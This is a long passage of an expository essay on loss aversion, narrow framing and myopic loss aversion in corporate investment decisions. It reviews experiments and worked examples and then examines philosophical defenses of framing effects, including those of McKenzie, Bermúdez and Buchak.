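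Tversky and Kahneman found the same failure in an experiment that put two choices on one sheet of paper. In Rabin and Bazerman's adaptation, people choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. In the original experiment, 84% took the sure gain and 87% gambled on the loss. Combined, these choices give a 75% chance of losing $760 and a 25% chance of gaining $240. The reverse choices, which only 3% made, give a 75% chance of losing $750 and a 25% chance of gaining $250, so they are $10 better whatever happens. Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker later asked people to choose directly between the two combinations, with smaller sums, and nobody picked the worse one.

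Working out a combined result is harder when there are many bets. Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, asked people about a single bet like Samuelson's and a set of 100 such bets.

| Group | Would accept one bet | Would accept 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| Evening MBA students | 64% | 75% |
| Coffee-shop visitors | 43% | 66% |
| Undergraduates | 77% | 50% |

The undergraduates became more cautious, although 100 such bets almost never lose money overall. Benartzi and Thaler then offered undergraduates a series of 150 independent bets for real money. The series was worth $6 on average and had a 1 in 300 chance of losing money overall. Acceptance rose from 49% when the students knew only the terms of the bets to 90% when they saw a picture of the combined odds.

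The students who knew only the terms estimated the chance of an overall loss at about one in four. Many of them were therefore refusing a much worse series than the one on offer, more because they misjudged the probability than because they strongly disliked losing. Benartzi and Thaler also changed the size of the loss in a single bet while keeping the combined odds the same, and people responded to the change. They may have dreaded each loss separately, or they may have guessed the total from the single bet. The jump to 90% suggests that this guess caused much of the reluctance.

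People with business training can also misjudge the risk of repeated gambles. In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, graduate business students judged gambles that they would play once, five times or 50 times. They knew that the spread of possible results grows with the number of plays, but they judged risk by the chance of losing money, which they overestimated. So telling a board that it has 20 good projects may do little to reassure it. The board also needs to see the odds for all 20 together, and the accuracy of those odds depends on the forecasts and on the assumption that the projects won't fail for the same reason.

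### Deciding less often

People can also combine bets over time. A loss-averse investor who checks a portfolio every day will see far more losses than one who checks it every few years. Benartzi and Thaler called the combination of loss aversion and frequent evaluation "myopic loss aversion." In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), the investors who saw their results most often took the least risk and earned the least money. When the experimenters raised every payoff enough to remove the losses, people took more risk, as loss aversion predicts.

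Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters designed the standard test in 1997. In each of nine rounds, participants received some money and decided how much of it to bet. A bet had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it, so the average gain was about 17% of the stake. Participants who decided for three rounds at a time bet more than those who decided and saw results every round.

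A loss-averse person has a reason to do this. With straight-line values, a bet of 1 in a single round is worth

⅓ × 2.5 − ⅔ × λ,

which is positive only if λ is below 1.25. Over three rounds with the same stake, only three losses in a row leave the person behind, and the chance of that is 8 in 27, or about 30%. The three rounds together are worth

(37.5 − 24λ)/27,

which is positive if λ is below about 1.56. Someone with Walasek and colleagues' average λ of 1.31 would refuse each round separately and accept three together. Someone with a λ of 2 would refuse both.

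Critics doubted that this happens outside such an extreme gamble. In 2017 John Beshears and colleagues tested investments that gained 25% or lost 10% and let participants carry their balance from one round to the next. They paid participants more than $200,000 in total and found no sign of myopic loss aversion.

Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger, in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2025), made these changes separately and in combination, with 2,245 students at universities in the Netherlands and Austria. In all six versions, students who decided for three rounds at a time invested more. The differences ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 standard deviations and were largest in the version that copied the 1997 design. In the most realistic version, which had 30 rounds, smaller returns and a running balance, these students invested 12 percentage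 points more of their money. The result held across more than 10,000 ways of analyzing the data.

This is the best evidence that grouping decisions makes people bolder, because the samples were large and every version showed an effect in the same direction. The effect may not appear with every gamble, though. Schwaiger and colleagues mention an earlier study in which changing the odds of Gneezy and Potters's bet to 50–50 removed it. Loss aversion would predict roughly this, because even a person with a λ of 2.5 would accept the 50–50 bet one round at a time, so grouping the rounds could do little to make people bolder.

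In the standard test, the groups differ both in how often they decide and in how often they see results, and researchers disagree about which difference matters. Bellemare, Krause and colleagues (2004), in *Myopic Loss Aversion*, found that changing only how often people saw results was enough to produce the effect. *Decision Flexibility, Not Information Feedback, Explains Myopic Loss Aversion* (2026) reports two studies that varied the two separately and found that only the frequency of decisions mattered. These studies deserve more weight because they were much larger.

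It is also the more convenient answer for a company, which can't sensibly hide results from its managers but can change how often they decide. *Causes, consequences, and cures of myopic loss aversion* found that most people kept the investment horizon they were given by default, whether long or short, so a long default might help. Among those who switched, more moved to the short horizon than to the long one. Companies have a better reason than these participants to want flexibility, because stopping a project that is going badly can save a lot of money. An annual commitment to a set of projects would therefore need an exception for those whose prospects have clearly changed.

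### McKinsey's ten projects

McKinsey's typical risk-averse manager wants a payoff of almost $170 million before putting $50 million into a single project with even odds. If there are ten such projects, a payoff of about $103 million per project is enough, barely above the $100 million a risk-neutral manager would want.

McKinsey blames such caution mainly on loss aversion and narrow framing, but the formula behind the example uses ordinary risk aversion, which has no reference point. The exponential formula from decision analysis reproduces both figures with a risk tolerance of about $91 million, provided the manager divides the same $50 million among the ten projects. If the manager takes on ten projects of $50 million each, the manager would need almost $170 million from each, in line with Samuelson's argument about repeated bets.

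A loss-averse manager with a λ of 2.4 would also want $170 million from one project, but would respond differently if they judged ten independent projects together. If they add up the results before weighing gains against losses, the gains offset many of the losses and λ applies only to any net loss. The table shows the payoff, in millions of dollars, that each manager would need for every $50 million invested.

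| Manager | One $50 million project | Ten $5 million projects | Ten $50 million projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary risk aversion | 170 | 103 | 170 |
| Loss aversion, λ of 2.4 | 170 | 113 | 113 |

McKinsey's comparison therefore accurately describes splitting a risk, which is what diversified shareholders do. If a manager's problem is loss aversion, judging ten full-sized projects together still removes about four-fifths of the extra payoff they demand, without changing how they feel about losing money. But the manager has to care about the total, and many have good reasons to care more about one project.

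### When refusing is best for the manager

Rabin and Bazerman describe a $100,000 investment with a 20% chance of returning $1 million. It earns $100,000 on average, but four times out of five the manager who proposed it will have to explain a failure. Suppose success would bring that manager a $20,000 bonus and failure would cost $10,000 in lost raises. The manager's own average result is

0.2 × $20,000 − 0.8 × $10,000 = −$4,000,

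so a manager who cares about pay should refuse, even with no loss aversion and a perfect grasp of the odds. The company could change the decision by offering a bonus of more than $40,000 or by not punishing the failure.

If ten managers each made an independent investment like this, the company would earn $1 million on average and lose money only if all ten failed, a chance of about 11%. Yet on average eight of the ten managers would be worse off. A BusinessDay article by the team that wrote the 2020 Harvard Business Review article makes a similar point about the committees that approve projects in each part of a company, which see few proposals. If a committee approved three such investments in a year, all three would fail about half the time, and its members might then lose their positions.

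The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls choices like these defensive decision making. *Risky Business*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a manager who hires a well-known national supplier even though a local one is cheaper and better, because nobody will blame them if the well-known supplier fails. But caution doesn't always protect a career. Researchers measured the loss aversion of Swedish fund managers in 2004, and the most loss-averse were the most likely to lose their positions. Fund managers answer for a whole portfolio, so their caution shows up as poor returns, whereas a company rarely finds out what it missed when a manager turns down a single project.

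In practice, a manager's dislike of losses is hard to distinguish from the effects of pay. McKinsey describes a senior executive at a technology company who could invest $20 million for an expected return of $30 million over three years, or $40 million for $100 million over five, with the same chance of failure. The executive chose the smaller investment, which made it easier to meet earnings goals in the early years. The executive may have been responding sensibly to a bonus plan, or may have felt any shortfall against the goals as a loss.

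A bonus target can act like a reference point. Suppose the company with the lost customer pays its manager a fixed bonus for reaching an earnings target, and the manager cares only about the bonus.

| Earnings target ($ millions) | Chance of bonus if refusing | Chance of bonus if investing | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or less | 100% | 100% | Either |
| Above 65, up to 75 | 100% | 50% | Refuse |
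| Above 75, up to 90 | 0% | 50% | Invest |
| Above 90 | 0% | 0% | Either |

This manager avoids risk when the target is within reach and takes risks when the project is the only way to earn the bonus. *The Effect of Performance Measures on Risk in Capital Investment Decisions* (Brown, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes two studies with similar results. In a 2008 experiment, people took more risk with low targets, less with moderately high ones, and more again with extremely high ones. A later study of chief executives' annual bonus plans found the same U-shaped pattern. So companies can make managers take more or less risk through pay alone, and gambling after falling short of a target doesn't prove that a manager is loss-averse.

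To separate the two explanations, Brown, Martin and colleagues held pay constant and changed only how project results were presented. Participants acted as division managers and chose between pairs of projects with the same expected value and expected pay but different risk. Some saw the results as return on investment (profit divided by the amount invested), and others saw them as residual income (profit minus the return the company requires on its money).

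The same result can be positive when measured as return on investment and negative when measured as residual income. If a company requires a 10% return and invests $700, a profit of $50 is a return on investment of about 7%, but a residual income of minus $20. People who saw return on investment chose riskier projects, and the difference came mainly from those who were already more risk-averse. Brown, Martin and colleagues suggest that when fewer outcomes look negative, cautious people worry less about falling short and pay more attention to the best results.

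Career risk can't explain that difference, because the choice of measure didn't change what anyone earned. The experiment resembles the case of the two analysts, with an accounting measure in place of a memo. The result is awkward for companies, since many finance specialists consider residual income the better guide to value. The experiment didn't test whether the riskier choices were better, and a risk-neutral company would have had no reason to prefer them, because all the projects had the same expected value.

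Incentives and loss aversion therefore both affect risk taking, but neither kind of study measures how much each contributes to the caution in McKinsey's executive survey. If incentives are the main cause, showing managers the combined odds won't help much, because they would still be risking their careers on single projects. The division heads who turned down Thaler's hypothetical investment may have understood that their chief executive would want every division to invest.

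### What companies can change

Kahneman told one of his co-authors that he was "much more optimistic about organizations than individuals", according to McKinsey, because organizations can set up systems to help people decide. The 2020 Harvard Business Review article, as quoted by Conversable Economist, assessed all the investments one high-performing company made in a year and calculated a "risk aversion tax" of 32%. By this estimate, the company could have improved its performance by nearly a third if it had followed its chief executive's tolerance for risk instead of that of junior managers. Chris Bradley of McKinsey apparently describes the same exercise, which he places at an investment bank.

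This single consultancy case can't show what a typical company loses. It also assumes that the chief executive's attitude to risk is the right one, although chief executives can be overconfident. The size of the tax also depends on the forecasts. If the $10 million project's chance of success is 38% rather than 50%, refusing it saves the company $500,000 on average instead of costing it $2.5 million.

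The main proposal is to decide on projects in batches. Staff at headquarters would rank all proposals by expected net present value, perhaps in relation to their cost, and accept them from the top until the money ran out. They would consider risk only after that, replacing some projects if too many depended on the same thing. Laboratory experiments support the central idea, since people accept more good bets when they see the combined odds or decide for several rounds at once. The experiments don't show that a company would earn more by waiting to collect its proposals, and some opportunities will disappear while it waits.

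McKinsey suggests a simpler rule: companies should be risk-neutral about any investment that takes up less than 5% to 10% of their investment budget. Managers would not raise the discount rate for these projects just because their results were uncertain. A company that invests $200 million a year would apply the rule to projects below a limit somewhere between $10 million and $20 million. This fits the theory well, as long as the small projects don't all share one risk. But the rule is supported by argument rather than by trials in companies, and adopting it would remove a check on optimistic forecasts. Teams could also split a large project into several small ones to stay under the limit.

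The hardest change is to reward good decisions instead of good luck. Rabin and Bazerman want companies to reward managers for bets with a positive expected value even when they turn out badly. In BusinessDay, the Harvard Business Review authors suggest rewarding people whose projects senior management approves, whatever the result. They would also judge the decision to build a plant separately from how well its manager builds it. If demand turned out to be weak, the project leader would not take the blame, but would still answer for construction errors.

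As Flyvbjerg pointed out, a team that is rewarded when the board approves its project has a strong incentive to manipulate the forecast, and it loses nothing if the project later does badly. The proposal would be safer if someone outside the team estimated the odds, or at least compared them with the record of similar projects.

McKinsey's alternative, judging managers on a group of projects, still holds them to results but reduces the role of luck. A manager with one project like the company's $10 million investment has a 50% chance of showing a loss. With ten independent projects of the same kind, the chance of an overall loss falls to 17%. If the manager had passed off ten projects with a 35% chance of success as even bets, it would be 51%, so the results would also help the company judge the manager's forecasts. Oil companies already judge exploration executives on many wells, and those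 executives are less averse to risk than most, though the system may not be the reason, since companies weren't assigned to it at random. Many managers never run ten projects of similar size, so their companies still have to decide how much of a single failure was bad luck.

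## Can a choice that depends on the description be rational?

Companies that train managers to ignore wording assume that a board makes a mistake when it refuses the $10 million project after one memo and accepts it after the other. Some psychologists and philosophers dispute this assumption and the principle behind it, description invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, considered the principle essential to any theory of how people should choose, although their own experiments had shown how often people violate it.

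### Why most theorists accept the principle

Expected utility theory rests on four main assumptions, which Tversky and Kahneman ranked by how hard each is to give up. Cancellation is the easiest to give up. It requires people to ignore any event that would leave them with the same result whatever they chose. Transitivity comes next, and requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Dominance and invariance are the hardest to give up. Dominance requires people to choose an option that is better in some circumstances and at least as good in all others, and invariance requires them to make the same choice however the options are described. Many theorists dropped cancellation because of puzzles that the economists Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg published in 1953 and 1961, and a few dropped transitivity to account for regret. Hardly any dropped invariance, and most assume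 it without saying so.

The case for invariance is clearest when only money is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. Another 128 people imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; 64% gambled. Both groups faced the same choice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $500 or $300. Regret can't justify the difference, because a person who chose badly would have the same thing to regret in either version.

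A board could obey invariance by converting every proposal to a standard form, such as final earnings, before judging it, or by ranking proposals by expected value. People automatically standardize what they see, so a white circle seen from an angle in dim light still looks round and white, but they don't automatically convert choices to a standard form.

When people can see that a rule applies, they usually follow it. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, one lottery paid at least as much as the other for every color of marble, and all 88 people chose it. The researchers then merged the colors that paid the same amount. The odds and payoffs stayed the same, but the comparison was harder to see, and 58% of 124 people chose the worse lottery. These people probably failed to notice that dominance applied, rather than rejecting it as a rule.

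It is less clear that people accept invariance in the same way. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who saw their conflicting answers to the two versions of the disease problem wanted to keep both answers and also to be consistent. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) point out that this report was anecdotal. They cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch in which 69% of the people who had switched answers agreed that the two versions deserved the same answer, but only 47% did in a second experiment.

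McKenzie and colleagues also showed people both versions of a similar problem and asked how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Among the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, the average rating was 0.4, slightly on the reasonable side. It was 1.3 among those who had switched answers between versions. Reading arguments for and against invariance hardly changed the ratings. Popular opinion therefore gives invariance only weak support. But people who defend their own switch may not have seen how switching can leave them worse off.

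### Two choices that waste $10

In Tversky and Kahneman's paired problem, 73% of the 150 students chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and also chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Only 3% made the opposite choice both times.

The gamble on the loss is the gamble on the gain with $1,000 subtracted from each outcome, so the two are equally spread out. A student who took the sure $240 gave up $10 of expected value to avoid that spread, then accepted the same spread in the other choice for no gain in expected value. Gambling on the gain and taking the sure loss instead would have left the risk unchanged and saved $10.

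For any amount of money, the unpopular pair offers at least as good a chance as the popular pair of ending up with more than that amount. Economists call this stochastic dominance, and anyone who prefers more money to less has reason to want the dominant pair. The popular pair can still come out ahead by luck, since the gambles are separate draws.

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, proved that the problem is general. Suppose a person judges choices one at a time, and the expected value they would give up to avoid a gamble changes when a fixed sum is added to every outcome. Then there is a pair of choices in which that person wastes money. Among people who maximize expected utility, only those who are risk-neutral or have an exponential utility function with a fixed risk tolerance are immune to this.

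Differently worded memos can have the same effect on a company. Suppose two of its divisions have each lost a customer, and each is considering the same $10 million project, with a forecast result of $75 million if it refuses. One manager decides for both, weighing losses 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains (λ = 2.25) and otherwise valuing money linearly. The first division's memo compares results with the forecast, so the manager refuses. The second division's memo compares them with last year's $100 million. Another company offers that division $1 million for the right to do the project, but the manager declines and invests, because an average shortfall of $22.5 million looks better than a certain one of $24 million.

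| Decisions | One project works | One project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse in the first division, invest in the second | $165 million | $140 million |
| Invest in the first division, sell the project in the second | $166 million | $141 million |

Although every figure the manager saw was accurate, the manager has taken on the same risk as in the second row and earned $1 million less.

Departments can produce this waste without any memos. Rabin and Bazerman observe that salespeople tend to seek risk and lawyers tend to avoid it, and they warn executives against hoping that the two will balance out. A company that takes bad bets in sales and refuses good ones in its legal department ends up with less money and probably no less risk.

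Most people who choose the worse pair evidently don't want it, since few choose it once the results are added up for them. When Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the paired problem in London for small amounts of real money, 28% of 53 participants chose the worse pair. When the researchers added up the results for another 45 participants, none chose it. In a survey that asked Americans about large imaginary sums, adding up the results cut the share who chose it from 66% to 6%.

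Another of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples is more troubling and more closely resembles the company's problem. The first choice was between nothing and an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500. The second was between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. A loss-averse person who judges them separately refuses the first gamble and accepts the second, which leaves an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The reverse decisions are better because they leave an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. About half of the participants made the worse pair of choices when they saw the choices separately, and 29% still chose it after the researchers had added up the results. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this. Adding up results for a board should greatly reduce such choices, but it won't necessarily eliminate them.

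People seldom add up the results of separate choices for themselves. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that their survey participants made about 89% of their decisions one at a time, with no clear difference by education. In three experiments reported in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) tested whether subjects combine their choices and rejected this for 85% to 100% of them.

### What the pair leaves open about one choice

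Many reasonable people who were offered only the choice between gains would take the sure $240, giving up $10 on average to avoid a three-in-four chance of getting nothing. Someone offered only the choice between losses can gamble without giving up any expected value. The dominance argument shows that the two decisions are wrong together, but it doesn't show which one to change. A consistently cautious person would change the decision about losses, and a risk-neutral person would change the decision about gains.

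The argument also depends on being able to add the results of separate choices together. This works for a company because every division's profit goes to the same shareholders. It is less obvious that it works for two choices made thirty years apart.

For a single project, the closest equivalent to the dominance argument is that a manager could lose money by switching back and forth. The manager with a λ of 2.25 would pay up to about $1.7 million to get out of the project after reading the forecast memo, and up to $2.5 million to get back in after reading the one about last year's earnings. A manager who did both would have spent about $4.2 million and ended up with the same project. This is a version of what economists call a money pump, and a board avoids the loss if it decides once and keeps to its decision.

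A board that reads one memo, votes and moves on may therefore suffer no identifiable financial loss. A more modest objection is that the board would have voted the other way if it had read the other memo, even though both memos accurately describe the same project. If one vote serves the company's aims better, whether the board cast that vote depended on which memo it happened to read.

There is an exception when the options have the same expected value, as in the disease problem and the finance managers' choice over a $600,000 loss. McKenzie and colleagues note that a risk-neutral person would then be indifferent, so either answer is acceptable under either description. The exception does not apply to the $10 million project, because investing is better on average.

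### When the wording is evidence

The best defense of reacting to a description is that people don't choose their words at random. In 2006, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie distinguished logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener gets no more relevant information from one than from the other. "Half full" and "half empty" can describe the same glass, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before, so the choice of phrase tells a listener something about the glass's history that neither phrase states.

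Sher and McKenzie applied this idea to the research team in Duchon, Dunegan and Barton's study, which had described the team's record by either its successes or its failures. Sher and McKenzie told some people that the team was impressive and others that it was not, then asked them to report its record to a manager. People were more likely to mention the number of successes when they had been told the team was impressive. A manager who gives more money to a team after hearing about its 30 successes in 50 projects, rather than its 20 failures, may therefore be responding to a real hint that the team is good.

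A risk-neutral director could switch between memos for this reason. Suppose half of the projects that reach the board are strong, with a 60% chance of success, and half are weak, with a 30% chance. Analysts describe 70% of the strong projects as recovery plans, but only 30% of the weak ones. They describe the rest as gambles with the company's money. The director doesn't know whether this project is strong or weak.

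| Memo | Chance that the project is strong | Chance of success | Decision at a break-even of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memo | 50% | 45% | Invest |
| "Recovery plan" | 70% | 51% | Invest |
| "Gamble" | 30% | 39% | Refuse |

The director here obeys every rule in Tversky and Kahneman's list. The descriptions aren't equivalent, because one is evidence of a stronger project than the other. But that is true only if the analysts' wording depends on the quality of the project. If they called 70% of strong projects and 70% of weak ones recovery plans, the director would learn nothing from the phrase and should put the chance at 45% under either description.

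The defense fails when the director is told the odds and believes them. If both memos give a 50% chance of success and the same costs and payoffs, a hint about the odds adds no information. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown that this kind of information explains framing effects in risky choices. In those choices, both options are described as gains or both as losses, so anyone using the defense must explain why describing both as gains would hint that the certain option is better.

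Directors may also doubt the printed odds or take a memo as advice, which can be sensible, especially when they know the analyst. But a director who has read both memos has both analysts' advice, so the order in which they arrived shouldn't matter. An experimenter could test this defense by telling managers that a coin toss had decided which description they would read. Managers whose choices still followed the wording could not justify them by saying that the wording was a hint.

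### What "saved" might mean

Another defense is that people understand the sentences differently from the experimenters. The psychologist David Mandel argued in 2014 that "200 people will be saved" naturally means that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" would then mean that at least 400 will die. On these readings, the certain program is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so people who switch are choosing correctly each time.

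Anton Kühberger had already found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the description of the certain option included both the 200 people who would be saved and the 400 who would not. This fits Mandel's account, but also the simpler idea that the extra words stop people from seeing only a gain or only a loss. However, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson reported in 2013 that the effect still occurs when the wording includes "exactly", and Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that it still occurs when experimenters remove the ambiguity.

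The "at least" reading is also hard to believe when the choice is between sums of money, as McKenzie and colleagues concede. Nobody who reads about a sure loss of $100 in an experiment expects to lose more than $100. Yet the people who imagined themselves $300 or $500 richer still switched.

This reading is more plausible in a company, where forecasts are rarely exact. A director might take "we will earn $75 million if we do nothing" as a cautious minimum. A risk-neutral director who thinks the real average is $78 million should refuse a project expected to earn $77.5 million. Another director might read "we will be $25 million short" as a minimum shortfall and become keener to invest. Both would be disagreeing with the forecast rather than reacting to a loss. The company can remove the ambiguity by printing a range next to the figure.

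### Unknown odds and the dislike of them

Some directors will also dislike having to guess the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's example, one box contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first box whichever color wins. No single estimate of the mix in the second box can explain this, because anyone who thinks red is less than 50% likely there must think black is more than 50% likely.

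Suppose the project team will say only that the chance of success lies somewhere between 35% and 65%. A board that plans for the lowest figure expects to lose money and refuses, while one that uses the middle of the range invests. Whether it is rational to plan for the lowest figure is an old dispute, separate from whether a rational choice can depend on the description. Both memos give the same range, so an ambiguity-averse board that sticks to its method will reach the same decision after reading either.

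### Extra caution about bad outcomes

Some philosophers think expected utility theory is too strict about risk itself. Lara Buchak, in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, argues that a rational person may care about the worst outcome more than its probability alone would justify. For a gamble with two outcomes, Buchak's formula is

value = *u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)],

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is a function that reflects how much the person will stake on that chance. A person starts from the worst that can happen and counts the possible improvement at a discount. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) equals *p*², an even chance of improvement counts as only a quarter.

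A manager who uses the *p*² version and values each dollar equally would value investing in the $10 million project at 65 + ¼ × 25, or $71.25 million, and so refuses and keeps $75 million. Measured from last year's $100 million, investing is worth −35 + ¼ × 25, or −$28.75 million, and refusing is worth −$25 million. The manager refuses again, and the gap is $3.75 million both times. Someone who accepts Buchak's theory can defend a board that always refuses, but can't use the theory to defend a board that refuses after reading one memo and invests after reading the other.

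The paired problem gives the same result. This manager would take the sure gain of $240 and the sure loss of $750, for a certain total loss of $510. That is $10 worse on average than the unpopular pair, but it carries no risk, so the manager is paying $10 for safety rather than wasting it.

Buchak's formula belongs to a family of theories that economists such as John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari developed in the 1980s. Tversky and Kahneman observed that these theories give up cancellation but keep invariance. In one of their experiments, 78% of 77 people preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the researchers divided both chances by four, 58% preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. That change of preference is inconsistent with expected utility theory but consistent with Buchak's theory, in which losing certainty can matter more than losing the same proportion of a small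 chance.

Then the researchers described the second choice in two stages. There was a 75% chance of winning nothing and a 25% chance of going on to a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and people had to choose in advance. The final odds were again 25% for $30 and 20% for $45, but now 74% chose the $30. A formula that uses only outcomes and their final odds treats the two descriptions alike. Anyone defending the people who switched would have to argue that the stages themselves matter.

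Rabin's calibration theorem addresses how cautious a board can sensibly be, while invariance concerns whether its caution stays the same when the same choice is described differently.

### Two true descriptions, two good reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further than the other defenders. In *Rational framing effects* (Bermúdez, 2022), he argues that a person can rationally prefer an act under one description and reject it under another while knowing it is the same act. His example is Macbeth, who would rather do his duty to the king than murder him, but would rather bravely take the throne than do his duty. Macbeth knows taking the throne means murdering the king. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Each description draws attention to a real reason, and he thinks a person who saw only one of these reasons would understand the situation less well.

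Applied to the company, the argument would be that the two memos highlight two of a good director's concerns, protecting the money the company has and recovering what it has lost. A director moved by both concerns would be thoughtful rather than confused.

Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, found Bermúdez's case original but unconvincing, and objected that Bermúdez says little about whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent. If they aren't, a person who chooses differently under each description hasn't been shown to be either rational or irrational. A different objection is that Macbeth's preferences hold only when other things are equal. He prefers courage to mere obedience, and obedience to murder. The act in front of him is both courageous and murderous, so he still has to decide how the whole act compares with obedience, and once he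 does, his preferences no longer form a cycle.

A case from the economist Thomas Schelling, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, shows why people eventually have to compare different descriptions of the same choice. A tax system can take childless couples as the standard and give families with children an exemption, or take families with two children as the standard and charge childless couples a premium. Schelling's students rejected a larger exemption for rich parents than for poor ones, but favored a larger premium for the childless rich than for the childless poor. Both answers appeal to fairness, but the exemption and the premium are the same difference in tax, and a country can enact only one set of rates. Seeing both descriptions helped the students by revealing a conflict they had to settle.

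Bermúdez's argument is strongest as advice about how to deliberate. He suggests, for example, that people can use one description of a temptation to help them resist it. A director who knows that talk of losses makes them too timid might reread the recovery memo before voting. But that director has already decided, on other grounds, which way they tend to err. Bermúdez treats the disease problem as a simpler case, in which the wording merely primes a response, so his theory offers little to a board that read only one memo and never considered the other.

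### When the board has no settled preference

A less dramatic defense, from McKenzie and colleagues, is that people often have no complete ranking of their options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without an exact price above which they wouldn't buy it. At $15 they have no reason to buy and no reason to refuse. This differs from exact indifference, because cutting the price by a few cents wouldn't make them buy. If the wording determines whether they buy, neither choice goes against anything they value.

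A board might be in this position about risk. Suppose the directors agree that the project's risk is a drawback, but can say only that avoiding it is worth between $1 million and $4 million. The expected gain of $2.5 million falls inside that range, so their values don't determine whether they should invest, and another $100,000 of profit wouldn't change that. They could refuse after one memo and invest after the other without making a mistake either time.

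They lose this defense when they decide more than once. In the two-division example, refusing the first project implies that avoiding the risk is worth at least $2.5 million. Investing in the second, despite the $1 million offer, implies that avoiding the risk is worth less than $1.5 million. Both figures are within the range, but together the decisions waste $1 million. McKenzie and colleagues accept that rational people with incomplete preferences must sometimes consider their earlier choices. A company's first vote should therefore set a price for risk that later votes follow, however the memos describe the projects.

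The range also needs a basis. By Smith's minimum risk tolerance, diversified shareholders would charge only about $78,000 for this project's risk. A board can be undecided about how much risk it is comfortable with even when its shareholders' interests are clear.

### If losing hurts

The remaining defense is that an outcome described as a loss is worse than the same outcome described another way, because people feel the loss. Wilson (2001), in *The Framing of Financial Decisions*, cites the psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who thought it irrational to base a choice on how a problem is worded but could see why people do. Accepting a certain loss guarantees dismay, while a gamble offers some chance of avoiding it. If the dismay is real, perhaps the calculation should include it along with the money.

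A theorist can defend almost any pattern of choice as rational by splitting outcomes more finely, a move the philosopher John Broome examined in *Weighing Goods* (1991). "Earning $65 million" and "earning $65 million and feeling that we lost $10 million" could count as two outcomes, and then a board that treats them differently has broken no rule. But if every difference counts, the rules of rational choice forbid nothing. Broome proposed distinguishing outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Real distress is such a difference, but a new description of the same experience is not.

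The defense therefore depends on what people will feel once they know the result. Kahneman and Tversky distinguish the value an outcome has in a decision from the value it has in experience. A director who reads the forecast memo in January may dread a $10 million loss. But by December the company will have earned $90 million, $75 million or $65 million, and the director will probably compare that figure with last year's and with the forecast, whichever memo they read. If so, the director will feel the same in December under both descriptions, and those feelings can't justify different decisions in January. Kahneman and Tversky add that a description sometimes shapes the later experience too. People who think of a payment as an insurance premium may mind it less than people who think of it as a loss.

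*The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence* (Reck and Seibold, 2023) shows that judgments about whether a change makes people better off depend on whether loss aversion counts as a genuine preference or a bias. If it is a genuine preference, moving the reference point changes people's welfare directly. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a director who reads the forecast memo and rejects the project has a value of zero, while one who reads the memo about last year and invests has a value of −34.2. Taken literally, these values imply that directors would be happiest if they saw only the forecast memo and rejected the project, but that would leave the company $2.5 million poorer on average.

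Kőszegi and Rabin offer a more careful version of the defense, suggesting that people react to news about their future. Someone may dislike a small setback today because it is bad news, even if it hardly changes what they can buy over a lifetime. Treating risks separately could therefore be sensible when their results arrive at different times. Rabin and Weizsäcker reply that this can't justify separate treatment in the paired problem, where both results arrive at once and the only news is the total. Company projects fall somewhere between these cases, because their results come in over several years and a manager hears each piece of bad news separately, while shareholders mostly see the company's overall profit.

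### Whose feelings count

Rabin and Bazerman accept that a person who would worry all through a vacation might be right to spend their own money on overpriced rental car insurance. They find it much less likely that leaders should follow their emotions at their organization's expense.

A director's distress is still real, but the director bears it, while the shareholders pay $2.5 million to prevent it. If nine directors each disliked the risk, avoiding it would have to be worth almost $280,000 to each of them for the refusal to break even. Few companies would knowingly pay a board that much to avoid one anxious year. If taking the risk would lead directors to resign or demand higher pay, the company can estimate those costs in money, and they belong in both memos.

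Even if shareholders are loss-averse too, a manager's loyalty to them can't justify a decision that depends on which memo the board reads. A diversified shareholder will never read either memo, and their feelings about the project, if they have any, will depend on the portfolio or the share price. Respecting shareholders' loss aversion might justify some caution about results that they would notice.

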